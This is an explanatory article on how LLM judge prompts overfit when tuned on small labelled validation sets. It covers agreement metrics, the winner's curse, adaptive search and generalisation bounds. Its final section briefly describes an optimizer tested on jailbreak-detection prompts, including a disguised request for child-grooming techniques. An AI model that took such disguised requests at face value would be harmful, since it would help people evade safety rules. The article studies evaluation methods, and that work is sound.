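# Overfitting and fragility when tuning LLM judge prompts on small validation sets

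## What is a judge prompt, and how is one tuned on labelled examples?

Developers now use large language models to check the output of other AI systems, and a model used this way is called a *judge*. It may mark a single answer, sort answers into categories, or pick the better of two. Its behaviour depends heavily on its *judge prompt*, which consists of the instructions, grading criteria, examples and output format that accompany every item it grades. (A *task prompt* tells a model to solve a problem itself.) Developers commonly try several judge prompts and keep the one whose verdicts best match a small collection of human labels, often fewer than a hundred. A prompt can match fifty labels because it expresses the standard behind them or because it happens to suit those fifty items, and the score alone does not show which. A prompt has *overfitted* if it matches human labels better on the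 items used for tuning than on new ones.

### The parts of a judge prompt

Suppose an online shop wants to know how often its support chatbot gives unacceptable answers. The judge prompt might open with a role ("You review answers from a shop's support assistant"), set out the refund policy, and state that an answer passes if it resolves the customer's question and gives the policy correctly. Two or three graded answers follow as examples. The prompt ends with an instruction to give a one-sentence reason and then the word PASS or FAIL. A program inserts one chat at a time, sends the whole text to a language model and records the verdict.

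Real judge prompts are longer. *Set up a basic judge model (part 1)*, on Google's Chrome for Developers site, prints one in full for a judge that decides whether a generated motto fits a company's brand. It has the same parts, with the written reason placed before the label so that the model works through the criteria before choosing. It also has a block of "critical instructions", one of which tells the judge not to penalise a motto for clashing with a secondary adjective if it captures the main tone. Instructions like this look like fixes for errors someone noticed, and any of them may be a sound general rule or a fix for one awkward item.

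### The tuning loop

To tune a judge prompt, a person who knows the subject first labels a sample of answers. The developer runs the judge on the same answers, reads the cases where the judge and the human disagree, rewrites the prompt and scores it again. Each version of the prompt is called a *candidate*. After some rounds, the developer keeps the candidate with the highest score.

*A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren, 2026) gives a complete example of tuning a prompt. The model graded student writing rather than an AI system's output, but the tuning process is the same. The task was to score how specific a student's study goal was from 0 to 2, and the first prompt named the scale without defining it. On ten conversations, the model matched the expert three times and scored one point too high the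 other seven. Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement score on which 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would give, was 0.222. The problem was visible in the model's explanation of one wrong score, which called the goal "specific, measurable, and actionable", although the rubric covered only specificity. After several rewrites, the researchers reached an alpha of 0.894. This is good evidence that reading errors can help repair an underspecified prompt. Because the figure comes from the development stage, however, it is weak evidence of how the final prompt would perform on new conversations.

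Tuning a judge prompt can take only a few rounds. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge For Evaluation* (Husain, 2024) describes tuning a judge for Honeycomb, a software company whose assistant turns plain-language requests into data queries. Husain sent the company's expert, Phillip Carter, spreadsheets of queries with the judge's critiques and verdicts, and Carter added his own. After three rounds of rewriting the prompt, agreement between the judge and Carter rose above 90%. Husain rewrote the prompt by hand, but programs called *optimizers* can also write and score candidate prompts.

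### Three jobs for the same labels

Tuning uses labelled items in three ways. The developer reads the judge's errors on the *feedback set* to write new candidate prompts, then uses scores on the *validation set* to choose which candidate to keep. The *held-out set* serves only to measure the chosen prompt.

The developer keeps the three sets apart to estimate the prompt's *true accuracy*, meaning its accuracy over the whole population of items it is meant for. Revising the prompt after reading its errors fits it to the items read. Choosing the candidate with the highest validation score favours whichever one was lucky on those items, a bias known as the winner's curse. Only the held-out set is free of both biases. Fang and colleagues suggest giving 10–20% of the labels to feedback, 40–60% to validation and 20–30% to the held-out set, and they tell researchers to freeze the list of candidates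 before scoring any of them on the validation items.

Few teams have enough labels to do this comfortably. Say the shop has 60 labelled answers, of which nine are failures. A held-out set of 18 answers would contain about three failures, and changing the verdict on one of them would move the measured share of failures caught by 33 percentage points. So teams use the same labels for more than one purpose. Hamel Husain and Shreya Shankar, who teach a course on evaluating AI products, recommend 100 to 200 labels for each kind of failure. Their *AI Evals* reserves 40–45% of these for a final test and uses a development set of the same size for both feedback and validation. They warn that a judge can overfit the development set even if none of its items appears in the prompt, because every decision the developer makes after seeing the results carries some information about those items into the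 next version.

*Set up a basic judge model (part 2)*, from Chrome for Developers, takes the merger further. The developer labels 30 to 50 items, reads the judge's errors on them, edits the prompt and repeats until agreement on the same items reaches a target such as 85%. Because the editing stops only when the target is reached, the final score on these items will meet it whatever the judge's true accuracy. The guide also includes a "final exam" of 20 fresh items. This is a real held-out set, but each item changes the score by five percentage points. The guide also recommends bootstrapping, which rescores the judge on random samples drawn with repeats from the labelled items. This shows how much the score depends on a few easy or hard items, but it cannot reveal overfitting because every item sampled was already used to tune the prompt.

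Commercial tools work with still fewer labels. According to Databricks' *Align LLM judges with human feedback*, the company's automated alignment gives reasonable results with 10 labelled examples and better ones with 50 to 100. The sample code gives the optimizer every labelled example it retrieves, so the user has to find others for testing.

### Measuring agreement

*Accuracy* is the share of items on which the judge's verdict matches the human label. Studies of pairwise comparison often call it exact match. *Sensitivity* is the share of real failures that the judge flags, and *specificity* is the share of acceptable answers that it passes. These definitions count a failure as the "positive" case, which suits a judge meant to catch bad output. Authors who count a pass as positive swap the two numbers.

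Accuracy misleads when one label is much more common than the other. Suppose a human expert passed 85 of 100 support answers and failed the other 15, and two judges grade the same answers. Judge A passes everything, while Judge B passes some answers the expert failed and fails some the expert passed.

| Human label | A: pass | A: fail | B: pass | B: fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass (85) | 85 | 0 | 73 | 12 |
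| Fail (15) | 15 | 0 | 3 | 12 |

Both judges have an accuracy of 85%. Judge A has a specificity of 100% but a sensitivity of zero, so it is useless for finding bad answers. Judge B catches 12 of the 15 failures (a sensitivity of 80%) and passes 73 of the 85 acceptable answers (a specificity of 86%).

*Chance-corrected agreement* puts the difference into one number. The usual measure is Cohen's kappa:

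κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected if the judge and the human each kept their own pass rate but assigned verdicts at random. Judge A passes 100% of answers and the human passes 85%, so pₑ = 1.00 × 0.85 + 0 × 0.15 = 0.85. This equals the observed agreement, so kappa is zero. Judge B passes 76% of answers, so pₑ = 0.76 × 0.85 + 0.24 × 0.15 = 0.68 and kappa is 0.53. If the human labels had been split evenly between pass and fail, 85% accuracy would have given a kappa of 0.70. Scott's pi, a similar measure, computes chance agreement from the pooled labels of both raters and is slightly below zero for Judge A.

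Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, prefer to choose a judge by the average of its sensitivity and specificity (balanced accuracy) rather than by kappa. This average is 50% for Judge A and 83% for Judge B. They object to kappa partly because it depends on how common failures are. If Judge B kept its sensitivity and specificity but only 2% of answers were failures, its kappa would fall from 0.53 to about 0.15. They also give a real case in which the better judge depends on the measure. On 1,000 items with 83 safety violations, one judge caught 63 violations and raised 133 false alarms, while another caught 47 and raised 69. The second judge has higher accuracy, 90% to 85%, but the first has higher balanced accuracy, 81% to 75%. Kappa, computed from the same counts, is higher for the second judge, at 0.42 to 0.38.

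Collot and colleagues call the first judge better because they want to compare how often different models misbehave. A team that pays a person to review every flag might reasonably disagree, since catching the extra 16 violations comes with 64 extra false alarms. The shop should choose its measure before tuning starts, because that choice will decide which candidate wins. If most of the answers are acceptable, scoring by accuracy favours prompts that behave more like Judge A.

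### How far raw agreement and kappa diverge in practice

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) reports the largest comparison of exact match and kappa. They ran 21 models as judges on three public benchmarks, all with the same pairwise prompt. On MT-Bench, a set of 2,391 comparisons with human preference labels, exact match exceeded kappa for every judge, by 33.8 to 41.3 percentage points (38.6 on average). Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest kappa, 0.51, and an exact match of 84.9%. The average gap was about 24 points on JudgeBench, whose labels record objective correctness, and about 10 on RewardBench.

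The paper attributes the gap to chance agreement, but chance cannot account for most of it on MT-Bench. With evenly split two-way labels, 85% agreement gives a kappa of 0.70. With the paper's three categories (first answer better, second better, tie), also evenly split, it gives 0.78. The reported kappas are near 0.48. A likelier cause is the treatment of ties. The exact-match figure leaves out every item that the humans called a tie, and the kappa figure apparently keeps them, so picking a winner on those items lowers a judge's kappa but not its exact-match score. RewardBench has no ties, and its gaps look like the ordinary correction for chance. GPT-4o matched 88.3% of labels there, which predicts a kappa of 0.77, and its actual kappa was 0.75. The MT-Bench result is a warning that two agreement figures for one judge may cover different items. Smaller gaps appear elsewhere. *LLM-as-a-Judge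 in Healthcare* (2026), a review, cites one study with 80% raw agreement and a kappa of 0.59 on the same data.

Norman and colleagues also distinguish agreement from repeatability. Qwen 3 8B gave almost identical verdicts when rerun on the same items, with a test–retest score of 0.992. Yet of all 21 judges, it was the most biased by the position of an answer in the pair. A judge can make the same mistake consistently, so the consistency checks that many guides recommend cannot replace comparison with human labels.

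### Errors in the human labels

All of these measures treat the human label as the truth, but people mislabel items and disagree with each other. In *Judge's Verdict*, Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025) collected three human annotations for each of 1,994 items and found an average kappa of 0.80 between annotators. A single expert can be inconsistent too. Carter said during the Honeycomb work that reading the judge's critiques had made him notice his own inconsistency on edge cases. Husain and Shankar describe "criteria drift", in which reviewers change their idea of a good answer as they read more answers, so early and late labels may follow different standards.

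Label errors limit what a score can mean. If a tenth of the shop's labels are wrong, a flawless judge scores 90%. A judge that is right 90% of the time, with mistakes unrelated to the labeller's, scores 82%, because it matches the label when both are right (81% of items) and when both are wrong (1%). Chrome for Developers' *Build an expert judge* asks for a kappa of at least 0.61 between the human experts before anyone tunes a judge on their labels. Its claim that a judge "cannot be more aligned than the humans who built it" is a sensible rule of thumb but not strictly true. Four of the 54 judges that Han and colleagues tested agreed with the human annotators more consistently than the annotators agreed with one another.

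A judge can also score above the limit by reproducing the labeller's mistakes, which raises its agreement with the labels but makes it less correct. Tuning a prompt on a few dozen items can have this effect. Correcting the labels helps, and Fang and colleagues recommend doing so and recording every change. But a developer who rechecks only the items where judge and labeller disagree will bias the score upward, because the errors they share are never reviewed.

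### Three separate problems

Tuning on few labels can go wrong in ways that need different remedies. Suppose the shop's chosen prompt agrees with 92% of its validation labels but would agree with only 86% of new ones. The inflated score will make the shop trust the judge too much, though the prompt may still be the best candidate. If a rejected candidate would have agreed with 89% of new labels, the shop has also chosen poorly, and correcting the reported score to 86% doesn't fix that. Agreement could then drop to 70% when the shop starts selling subscriptions or the provider updates the model behind the judge. A held-out set from the same month as the tuning labels would reveal the inflated score. It would reveal the poor choice only if the shop also ran the rejected candidates on it, and if the shop then used those results to pick a new winner, the held-out set would become a second validation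 set. The held-out set would not reveal the drop caused by subscriptions.

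## Why does the winning prompt score better than it deserves?

A judge prompt's score on a validation set equals its true accuracy plus an error that depends on which items happened to land in the set. For a single prompt written before anyone saw those items, the error averages zero across possible samples. When several prompts compete, the top scorer usually wins partly through accuracy and partly through luck, so its error is positive on average. This bias, called the winner's curse, occurs even if the model behind the judge learns nothing. Fang and colleagues point out that the same bias arises when researchers choose between questionnaire designs using a single sample.

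### Twenty equally good prompts

Suppose the shop has 20 candidate prompts, and each would agree with the human label on exactly 80% of all support answers. The shop scores them on 50 labelled answers. One candidate's score then has a standard error of

√(0.80 × 0.20 / 50) = 0.057

or 5.7 percentage points, so a score of 74% or 86% would be unremarkable. A given candidate has only a 5% chance of getting 45 or more of the 50 right. With 20 candidates whose errors are independent, the chance that at least one of them does so is 63%.

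The largest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner's expected score is 80 + 1.87 × 5.7, or about 90.6%. The normal curve is slightly off near 100%, and the exact binomial figure is 89.9%. The winner would score 80% on new answers, like all the other prompts, so the whole excess is due to luck.

The multiplier, m(K), depends only on the number of candidates K. It is 0.56 for two candidates, 1.03 for four, 1.54 for ten, 1.87 for 20 and about 2.5 for 100. Much of the inflation therefore comes from the first few candidates, so even a developer who tried only four prompts by hand should expect the winner's score to be inflated.

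Assuming independent errors is pessimistic, because all the candidates are scored on the same 50 answers and most are rewrites of one another, so they tend to get the same items wrong. If the errors were independent, two of these prompts would differ in correctness on about 16 of the 50 items. With a correlation of 0.8, they would differ on about three. Part of the luck in each score would then be shared, because the sample is easy or hard for every candidate, and the rest would be specific to that candidate. Shared luck moves every score together, so it doesn't affect which candidate wins. The standard error of the individual part is 5.7 × √(1 − 0.8), or 2.5 points, and the winner's expected score drops to 80 + 1.87 × 2.5, or 84.7%.

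The table gives the winner's expected score for other cases in which every candidate's true accuracy is 80%.

| Candidates | 50 items, independent | 50 items, correlation 0.8 | 200 items, independent | 200 items, correlation 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 83.2% | 81.4% | 81.6% | 80.7% |
| 4 | 85.8% | 82.6% | 82.9% | 81.3% |
| 10 | 88.7% | 83.9% | 84.4% | 81.9% |
| 20 | 90.6% | 84.7% | 85.3% | 82.4% |

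Quadrupling the number of labels halves the bias. Correlation between the prompts' scores also lowers the bias, but it doesn't reduce the uncertainty. With 50 items and a correlation of 0.8, the sampling error the prompts share has a standard deviation of 5.1 points on its own, so the winner's score could easily be several points too high or too low.

The bias is worse if the shop selects on sensitivity, because sensitivity is measured only on real failures, and just nine of the shop's 60 labels are failures. If each of 20 candidate prompts truly catches 80% of failures and their errors are independent, there is a 94% chance that at least one catches all nine and scores 100%.

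### Why the bias never averages below zero

Decision analysts call the same effect the optimizer's curse, a name from *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006). That paper describes managers who rank projects by estimated value and then find that the chosen one disappoints. The result doesn't require normal distributions or equally good candidates. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a very short proof that applies directly to prompts.

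Suppose W is the candidate with the highest validation score, B is the candidate with the highest true accuracy, and a prompt's error is its score minus its true accuracy. W scores at least as high as B and is no more accurate, so W's error is at least as large as B's. B is the same prompt whichever validation items are drawn, so its error averages zero across random validation sets. W's error must therefore average zero or more.

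The proof requires each candidate's score to be unbiased before anyone picks a winner. This holds when the developer wrote every candidate prompt without looking at the validation items.

### When some prompts really are better

Equal candidates are the worst case for the winner's score. If one prompt is clearly better than the rest, it usually wins on merit and needs no special luck to do it. Smith and Winkler worked out the size of this effect for three options with evenly spaced true values and independent errors, though a mistake in their simulation made the bias vanish too fast. The right numbers are in Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*. In units of the standard error, the bias is 0.85 when the three options are equal, 0.78 when neighbours are 0.4 apart, 0.54 when they are 1 apart and 0.07 when they are 3 apart. (The original paper printed 0.22 where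 the correction has 0.54.)

On 50 items, the standard error of a prompt's accuracy is about 5.7 points. If three prompts had true accuracies of 74%, 80% and 86%, the winner would still score about three points too high on average. Rewrites of a decent judge prompt often differ by much less than six points. If the three were about two points apart, the bias would be almost as large as if they were equally accurate, and the best one would win only half the time.

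A more general formula comes from Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*. They studied loops in which a language model rewrites a task prompt, a program scores several rewrites against the current prompt on the same items, and the best one replaces the current prompt if it scores higher. The algebra is the same for judge prompts. For candidate k, the model is

Δ̂ₖ = Δₖ + c + ηₖ

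and its parts are:

- Δ̂ₖ is the measured gain, meaning the candidate's score minus the current prompt's score on the validation items.
- Δₖ is the true gain over the current prompt. True gains vary between candidates as a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation s.
- c is the error that all candidates share, because they face the same items and the same current prompt. On fresh items its mean is zero.
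- ηₖ is the candidate's own error, with mean zero and standard deviation e.

Let K be the number of candidates and m(K) the multiplier from the worked example. (Hu and Tang write it κ, but it has nothing to do with Cohen's kappa.) The measured gains differ from one another with a variance of σ² = s² + e², of which a share h² = s²/σ² reflects real differences. The expected overstatement of the winner's gain is

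(1 − h²) × σ × m(K) + E[c]

where E[c] is the average shared error, which drops out on fresh items.

The winner's measured gain is, on average, σ × m(K) higher than the average candidate's, because the winner is the largest of K draws with standard deviation σ. Only the share h² of that lead is real, and the rest is overstatement. This is regression to the mean, which is also why the children of very tall parents tend to be tall but shorter than their parents. The mean true gain μ cancels out. If the candidates are identical, s is zero and the formula reduces to e × m(K), which gives the 4.7 points in the worked example.

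The next table applies the formula to 20 candidates and 50 fresh items, with e still at 2.5 points. All figures are percentage points, and a lead is the distance above the average candidate.

| True spread s | Winner's measured lead | Winner's true lead | Overstatement | Best candidate's true lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.7 | 0.0 | 4.7 | 0.0 |
| 1 | 5.1 | 0.7 | 4.4 | 1.9 |
| 2.5 | 6.6 | 3.3 | 3.4 | 4.7 |
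| 5 | 10.5 | 8.3 | 2.1 | 9.3 |

When the prompts' true accuracies have a standard deviation of one point, the winner leads by about five points, and nearly all of that lead is luck. When the standard deviation is five points, most of the lead is real. A measured lead of ten points therefore deserves much more trust than a lead of five, even with the same number of labels.

A developer can get a rough value of e from the item-level results by computing the variance of the item-by-item difference in correctness between two candidates, dividing it by twice the number of items, and taking the square root. Items that both candidates get right, or both get wrong, don't help show which is better. In Hu and Tang's experiments, the variance of the difference between a rewrite and the current prompt ranged from about 0.03 to 0.2 per item. In the example with a correlation of 0.8, the variance is 0.064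 between any two prompts, so that example is not extreme.

Keeping a rewrite only when it beats the current prompt can make the bias larger. Suppose a developer tests one rewrite that is truly 2.5 points worse than the current prompt, and the measured difference has a standard error of 2.5 points. The measurement is unbiased, but the rewrite still appears to be an improvement 16% of the time. In those cases, the developer records an average gain of 1.3 points for a change that made the prompt 2.5 points worse, an overestimate of 3.8 points. This matters most late in tuning, when the obvious faults have been fixed and most rewrites make the prompt worse.

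### When earlier scores shape later candidates

Developers rarely write all their candidate prompts before tuning starts. They usually use earlier results to write new candidates, then score those on the same items. This adaptive reuse breaks the assumption behind the proof. The seventh candidate was shaped by how the first six scored on these 50 answers, so its error need not average zero, even before anyone compares it with the others.

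Developers who read the errors can overfit, but so can those who see only total scores. For example, a developer might have 50 borderline answers whose labels are coin tosses, so that no rule can be right more than half the time on new ones. The developer tries 20 arbitrary rules and sees only how many of the 50 answers each gets right. They keep the rules that scored above half, reverse those that scored below half, and build a final rule that takes the majority verdict of all 20. The final rule's expected score on the same 50 answers is about 69%, although its true accuracy is still 50%. Picking the best of 21 rules from a fixed list would give an expected score of about 63% on those answers.

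The final rule scores so well because each total reveals a little about the labels, and the developer combined 20 of these hints. A real judge prompt is much harder to shape than a majority vote, and nobody tunes one this way on purpose. Still, counting the candidates does not limit the possible bias once earlier results influence later candidates. This is also why Fang and colleagues want developers to fix the list of candidates before using the validation set.

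Reuse has a second effect, which works partly in the other direction. The current prompt was selected after a lucky score on these items, so a new candidate tested on the same items is at a disadvantage unless it shares that luck. Without shared luck, the average shared error E[c] in Hu and Tang's model becomes negative. They call this possible mechanism "lock-in". Each later gain may then be less exaggerated than the formula predicts for fresh items, while the current prompt's own score stays too high. Lock-in can also prevent slightly better prompts from being selected. The balance of these effects depends on how much luck a rewrite shares with its parent, which can't be calculated from the formula, but measurements of real tuning loops can at least show the total effect.

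It is also somewhat unclear what a tuned score is supposed to estimate. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the question of which candidate looked best on the items used in the search from the question of how well a prompt would do on new items, on average, if someone reran the whole tuning procedure and used whatever prompt came out. The two questions have the same answer when there is no search, but their answers differ under adaptive search because the data determined which prompt was produced. The paper offers a way to report accuracy after a search, but it requires separate items for the evaluation, and its guarantees apply only after the search has finished and the shortlist is frozen.

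### An inflated score and a worse choice

The 20 identical prompts produce the largest exaggeration. The shop believes its judge is 90% accurate when it is really 80% accurate, but it loses nothing by using the winner because no other candidate would have been better.

In *Valuing Winners*, Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026) study A/B tests, in which companies compare versions of a product. They show that the gap between the winner's score and its own true value always equals the gap between that score and the best option's true value, plus the regret, which is the value lost by choosing the wrong option. In the shop's earlier case, the chosen prompt scored 92% but had a true accuracy of 86%, while a rejected candidate had a true accuracy of 89%. The score was therefore six points too high, of which three were the gap between the score and the best prompt's true accuracy and three were regret.

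In the table for 20 candidates, regret is the best candidate's true lead minus the winner's. It is zero when the candidates are identical, 1.2 points at a spread of one point, 1.4 at a spread of 2.5 and 1.0 at a spread of five. Regret peaks at the middle spread because the differences there are big enough to matter but small enough to miss with 50 items. Overstatement falls steadily as the spread grows. In this model, the winner's curse does more to inflate the shop's estimate of its judge than to make the judge worse.

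Choices can be much worse when the search is long or the candidates are very flexible. The standard evidence is Cawley and Talbot (2010), *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, which tuned the settings of conventional statistical classifiers, not prompts. In one experiment, they generated 1,000 artificial data sets of 64 points each and had a program adjust the settings to minimise the error estimated by cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on part of the data and tests on the rest. The estimated error kept falling for as long as the program ran, but the average error on fresh data fell only for the first 30 to 40 steps and then rose. Cawley and Talbot call this over-fitting in model selection.

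They also compared a simple classifier with a more flexible version on 13 benchmark data sets. The flexible version had a separate setting for every input variable and included the simple classifier as a special case, so with ideal settings it would have done at least as well. Instead, it had the higher error on most of the data sets, even though its selection score was usually better. On the heart disease data, the flexible version had the better selection score (37.0 versus 42.6, where lower is better) but the higher test error (22.8% versus 16.7%). The extra settings had given the search more ways to fit chance patterns in the sample. The flexible version was significantly better on one data set, which was made up of image features.

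By analogy, a judge prompt with 15 separately worded exceptions should be easier to overfit than one with three criteria. This is plausible, but a person or language model rewriting a prompt doesn't adjust numbers step by step, and a sensible new criterion can help on every future item. The analogy is a reason to test long prompts more carefully, but it doesn't show that they are worse.

Cawley and Talbot's account of the cause applies to prompts more directly. The error in a selection score consists of bias, which is how far the score is off on average, and variance, which is how much it changes from sample to sample. Bias matters little when choosing between candidates, because a validation set that is ten points too easy for every candidate still puts them in the right order. Variance causes the search to choose the wrong candidate. When Cawley and Talbot drew 100 random validation sets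 of 64 items and 100 of 256, the larger sets led to choices clustered much more tightly around the best settings, with fewer bad outliers. Bias matters more when reporting the winner's accuracy, because an estimate that is always ten points too high is no use, however little it varies.

### Are prompts too simple to overfit?

There is a reasonable argument that the worry about overfitting is overdone. A neural network with millions of adjustable weights can memorise a small data set outright. A prompt is a short text drawn from a finite vocabulary, and the model that reads it stays fixed, so it may lack the capacity to memorise much.

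The basic version of the argument is the union bound. For one prompt fixed in advance, the chance that its score on n items misses its true accuracy by more than t is at most 2·exp(−2nt²). With K prompts, the chance that any of them misses by that much is at most the sum of the separate chances, or 2K·exp(−2nt²). Setting this equal to a small probability δ and solving for t gives

t = √( ln(2K/δ) / (2n) )

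For 100 fixed candidates and 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), t is about 20 percentage points with 100 items and about 6 with 1,000. The bound holds for all 100 candidates at once, so it covers the winner no matter how the developer picked it.

For a single prompt, the margin would already be 14 points with 100 items and 4 with 1,000. Trying a fixed list of 100 prompts widens it by only about half, because the number of candidates enters the bound through a logarithm. But a margin of 20 points is too wide to tell whether a judge is right 80% or 90% of the time. The union bound also ignores the similarity between candidates. For 20 prompts and 50 items, it allows an error of 26 points, while the average excess in the worked example was 4.7 or 10.6.

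The simple bound stops working when the search reuses the validation set adaptively, because K then has to include every prompt the search *might* have tried. Suppose a program writes 20 candidates in turn and learns after each only whether the score improved. With two possible results each time, there are about a million prompts it could have written. With 100 validation items, the margin is 18 points for a fixed list of 20 prompts and 30 points for this search. If the program also reads its errors on the validation items, each round has many more than two possible results, and K soon becomes unmanageably large.

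One way out is to cover every prompt that anyone could write. Akinwande, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding prompt engineering may not require rethinking generalization*, did this with a PAC-Bayes bound, which gives a smaller margin to hypotheses that seemed likely before the data arrived. They let a language model decide what seems likely. If the model gives a prompt the probability P, then with confidence 1 − δ

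true error ≤ measured error + √( (ln(1/P) + ln(n/δ) + 2) / (2n − 1) )

The margin widens as P shrinks, so it is modest for a natural sentence, which has a fairly high P, and wide for a string of odd tokens that happens to fit the sample, which has a tiny one. The guarantee covers all prompts at once, so it holds regardless of how many the developer tried or how adaptive the search was, provided that the language model's probabilities did not depend on the validation labels.

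Akinwande and colleagues tested image-classification prompts, not judge prompts. They used CLIP, a model that matches pictures with short texts, and a greedy search that built a text for each class one token at a time. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the prompts had an error of 2.3% on training images and 2.8% on test images. The PAC-Bayes upper bound on test error was 6.3%, which is tight for such a guarantee, while the union bound over all possible token strings was 12.8%. When the researchers gave a share of the training images random labels, accuracy on training and test images fell together, which suggests that the prompts could not memorise noise.

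Those results used tens of thousands of labelled images. With 20 images per class, or 200 in all, the same kind of search reached a training error of 2.0% and a test error of 13.8%. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the figures were 15.6% and 36.7%. Short discrete prompts clearly overfit when labels were scarce. The bounds still held, but they were very loose, at about 63% and 64% error.

Judge prompts are also not especially short. If a rubric has 300 tokens and the language model gives each token a probability of 37% on average, ln(1/P) is 300. With 100 labels, the margin is then more than 100 percentage points, so the bound allows any error rate. Reducing the margin to ten points would take about 16,000 labels.

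A better-informed language model can shrink that margin. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (Madras, Safyan and Zhang, 2025) argues that the earlier method gives no usable guarantee below about 1,000 items, and tries to fix this by telling the language model what the prompt is for, which makes sensible prompts much more probable. The test task was close to judging. Gemini 2.0 Flash decided whether online comments were hate speech, with at most 160 labelled comments per prompt. An optimizer that minimised the bound settled on "Is this hate speech?", which had a test error of 11.2% and a bound of 46.8%. That bound is better than the 50% error of a coin toss, but not by enough to be of much practical use.

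When the optimizer maximised accuracy alone, it produced a long question listing race, religion and other characteristics. That prompt had a lower training error than the short one (8.7% against 13.1%) but a higher test error (14.1% against 11.2%). Overfitting would produce this pattern, though this is only one small experiment. The result also fits the idea behind PAC-Bayes that a simple prompt which does well on few labels deserves more trust than an elaborate one with a slightly better score.

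All of these bounds limit the gap between measured and true accuracy, but they do not guarantee that the winner is the best candidate. They assume that the validation items are a random sample of the items the judge will score, with labels worth matching. Because they apply to accuracy, which is an average over items, they do not carry over directly to kappa. Akinwande and colleagues add the condition that the underlying model must not have seen the tuning items during training. They could not check this for CLIP, whose training data are not public, and a developer who tunes a judge on a public benchmark usually can't check it either.

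## How do people and automated optimizers search for a prompt?

The size of the winner's curse depends on how many candidate prompts a developer scores and whether the same labels were used to write them. A person working by hand scores few prompts but reads every error. Some optimizers score dozens of prompts without reading any errors, while others score dozens and read the errors too.

### The manual loop

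Husain's guide, *Using LLM-as-a-Judge For Evaluation*, bases the tuning loop on an expert's written critiques. The expert starts by marking about 30 outputs pass or fail, with a critique of each, and continues until no new kinds of failure appear. The person tuning the prompt then adds some of these critiques to it as graded examples, and repeatedly compares the judge's verdicts with the expert's and rewrites the prompt.

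After two rounds, Husain relies less on random samples and looks for more cases like the errors already found. This exposes faults quickly, but agreement on those cases doesn't estimate agreement on ordinary traffic.

Each round has to wait for the expert, so the loop produces few candidates. The Honeycomb judge took three rounds, and Husain charted the agreement rate for each. Such a chart omits wordings that a developer tries on a few items and drops between rounds, and any changes to the model or output format. Developers seldom log these, so the total number of candidates is usually unknown.

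The Honeycomb prompt also shows how labelled items get into a prompt's wording. In one of its graded examples, a user asked for a count "per hour" and the assistant wrote a query covering a single hour. The expert's critique rejects the query because an hourly pattern needs "at least 36000 seconds" (ten hours) of data. The rule is sensible, but the ten-hour figure comes from one case. If that case is also in the validation set, the judge's prompt already contains the expert's grade for it.

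Narrow rules can inflate a validation score much more than copied examples can. If three of the shop's 50 validation answers appear in the prompt and the judge copies their verdicts, a judge that is otherwise right 80% of the time scores 81.2% on average. If the judge instead gets 40 of the 50 right, and the developer reads the ten errors and adds five exceptions that each fix one answer and never apply to another, the score rises to 90% while true accuracy stays at 80%. Picking the best of six equally good prompts not fitted to these answers would inflate the score by about seven points, even if their errors were independent.

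### Graders who change their standard

The labels can change as well as the prompt. For *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) built EvalGen, a tool for creating automatic graders, and watched nine practitioners use it. EvalGen suggests criteria, and GPT-4 writes several candidate checks for each one, as Python code or a judge prompt. Meanwhile the user grades outputs as good or bad, and EvalGen keeps the check for each criterion that best matches those grades. Most participants worked on a model that extracted well-known names from tweets, and some stopped after ten grades. EvalGen then shows a "report card" of how well the chosen checks match the user's grades. Because the same grades were used to select the checks, the report card is open to the winner's curse.

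In the study that introduced the term "criteria drift", Shankar and colleagues found that people need criteria to grade outputs but work out those criteria by grading. Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria after seeing new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them at first failed any output that listed something other than a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs, they wanted to pass those in which most entries were proper nouns. One participant also twice gave a bad grade just to be consistent with earlier grades.

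Some drift is an improvement, since a rubric that nobody has tried on real outputs is often vague. But a prompt can then score well by fitting a mixture of old and new standards. Drift can also raise agreement when the prompt hasn't changed. If the judge and expert disagree on eight of 50 answers, and the expert reads the judge's reasons and changes three labels to match, agreement rises from 84% to 90%. The three new labels may well be right, but the six-point increase is not evidence that the judge has improved.

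Shankar and colleagues doubt that a team's criteria ever fully settle, so waiting for them to do so may not work. People adapt their standard to the outputs they see, and a new model produces new outputs. This explanation is plausible, but the study's sessions lasted about an hour and can't show what happens after weeks of grading.

### Optimizers that read errors

ProTeGi (Prompt Optimization with Textual Gradients) automates the cycle of reading a prompt's errors and rewriting the prompt. *Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search* (Pryzant, Iter and colleagues, 2023) describes it in these steps.

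1. Run the current prompt on a batch of labelled items and collect the errors.
2. Show a language model four errors at a time and ask for reasons why the prompt could have caused them.
3. Have the model edit the prompt to address each reason, then paraphrase each edit twice.
4. Keep a random eight of the new candidates for each parent prompt and score them on small samples of labelled items, spending more of the budget on those that are doing well.
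5. Carry the best four forward as parents and repeat for six steps.

With these settings, the algorithm compares up to 168 candidates, with eight in the first step and 32 in each of the other five. It draws both the errors and the scores from the same training data.

The test prompts classified text as hate speech, lies, sarcasm or attempts to get around an AI system's safety rules (jailbreaks). They were task prompts, though classification resembles judging. In one case the prompt failed to flag a message that asked about child-grooming techniques "for my school project". According to the written critique, the prompt focused too narrowly on jailbreaks. The rewrite then replaced the whole task with detecting whether a message was related to child grooming, because of one error. Scoring should eliminate such a candidate, but a less drastic distortion could survive.

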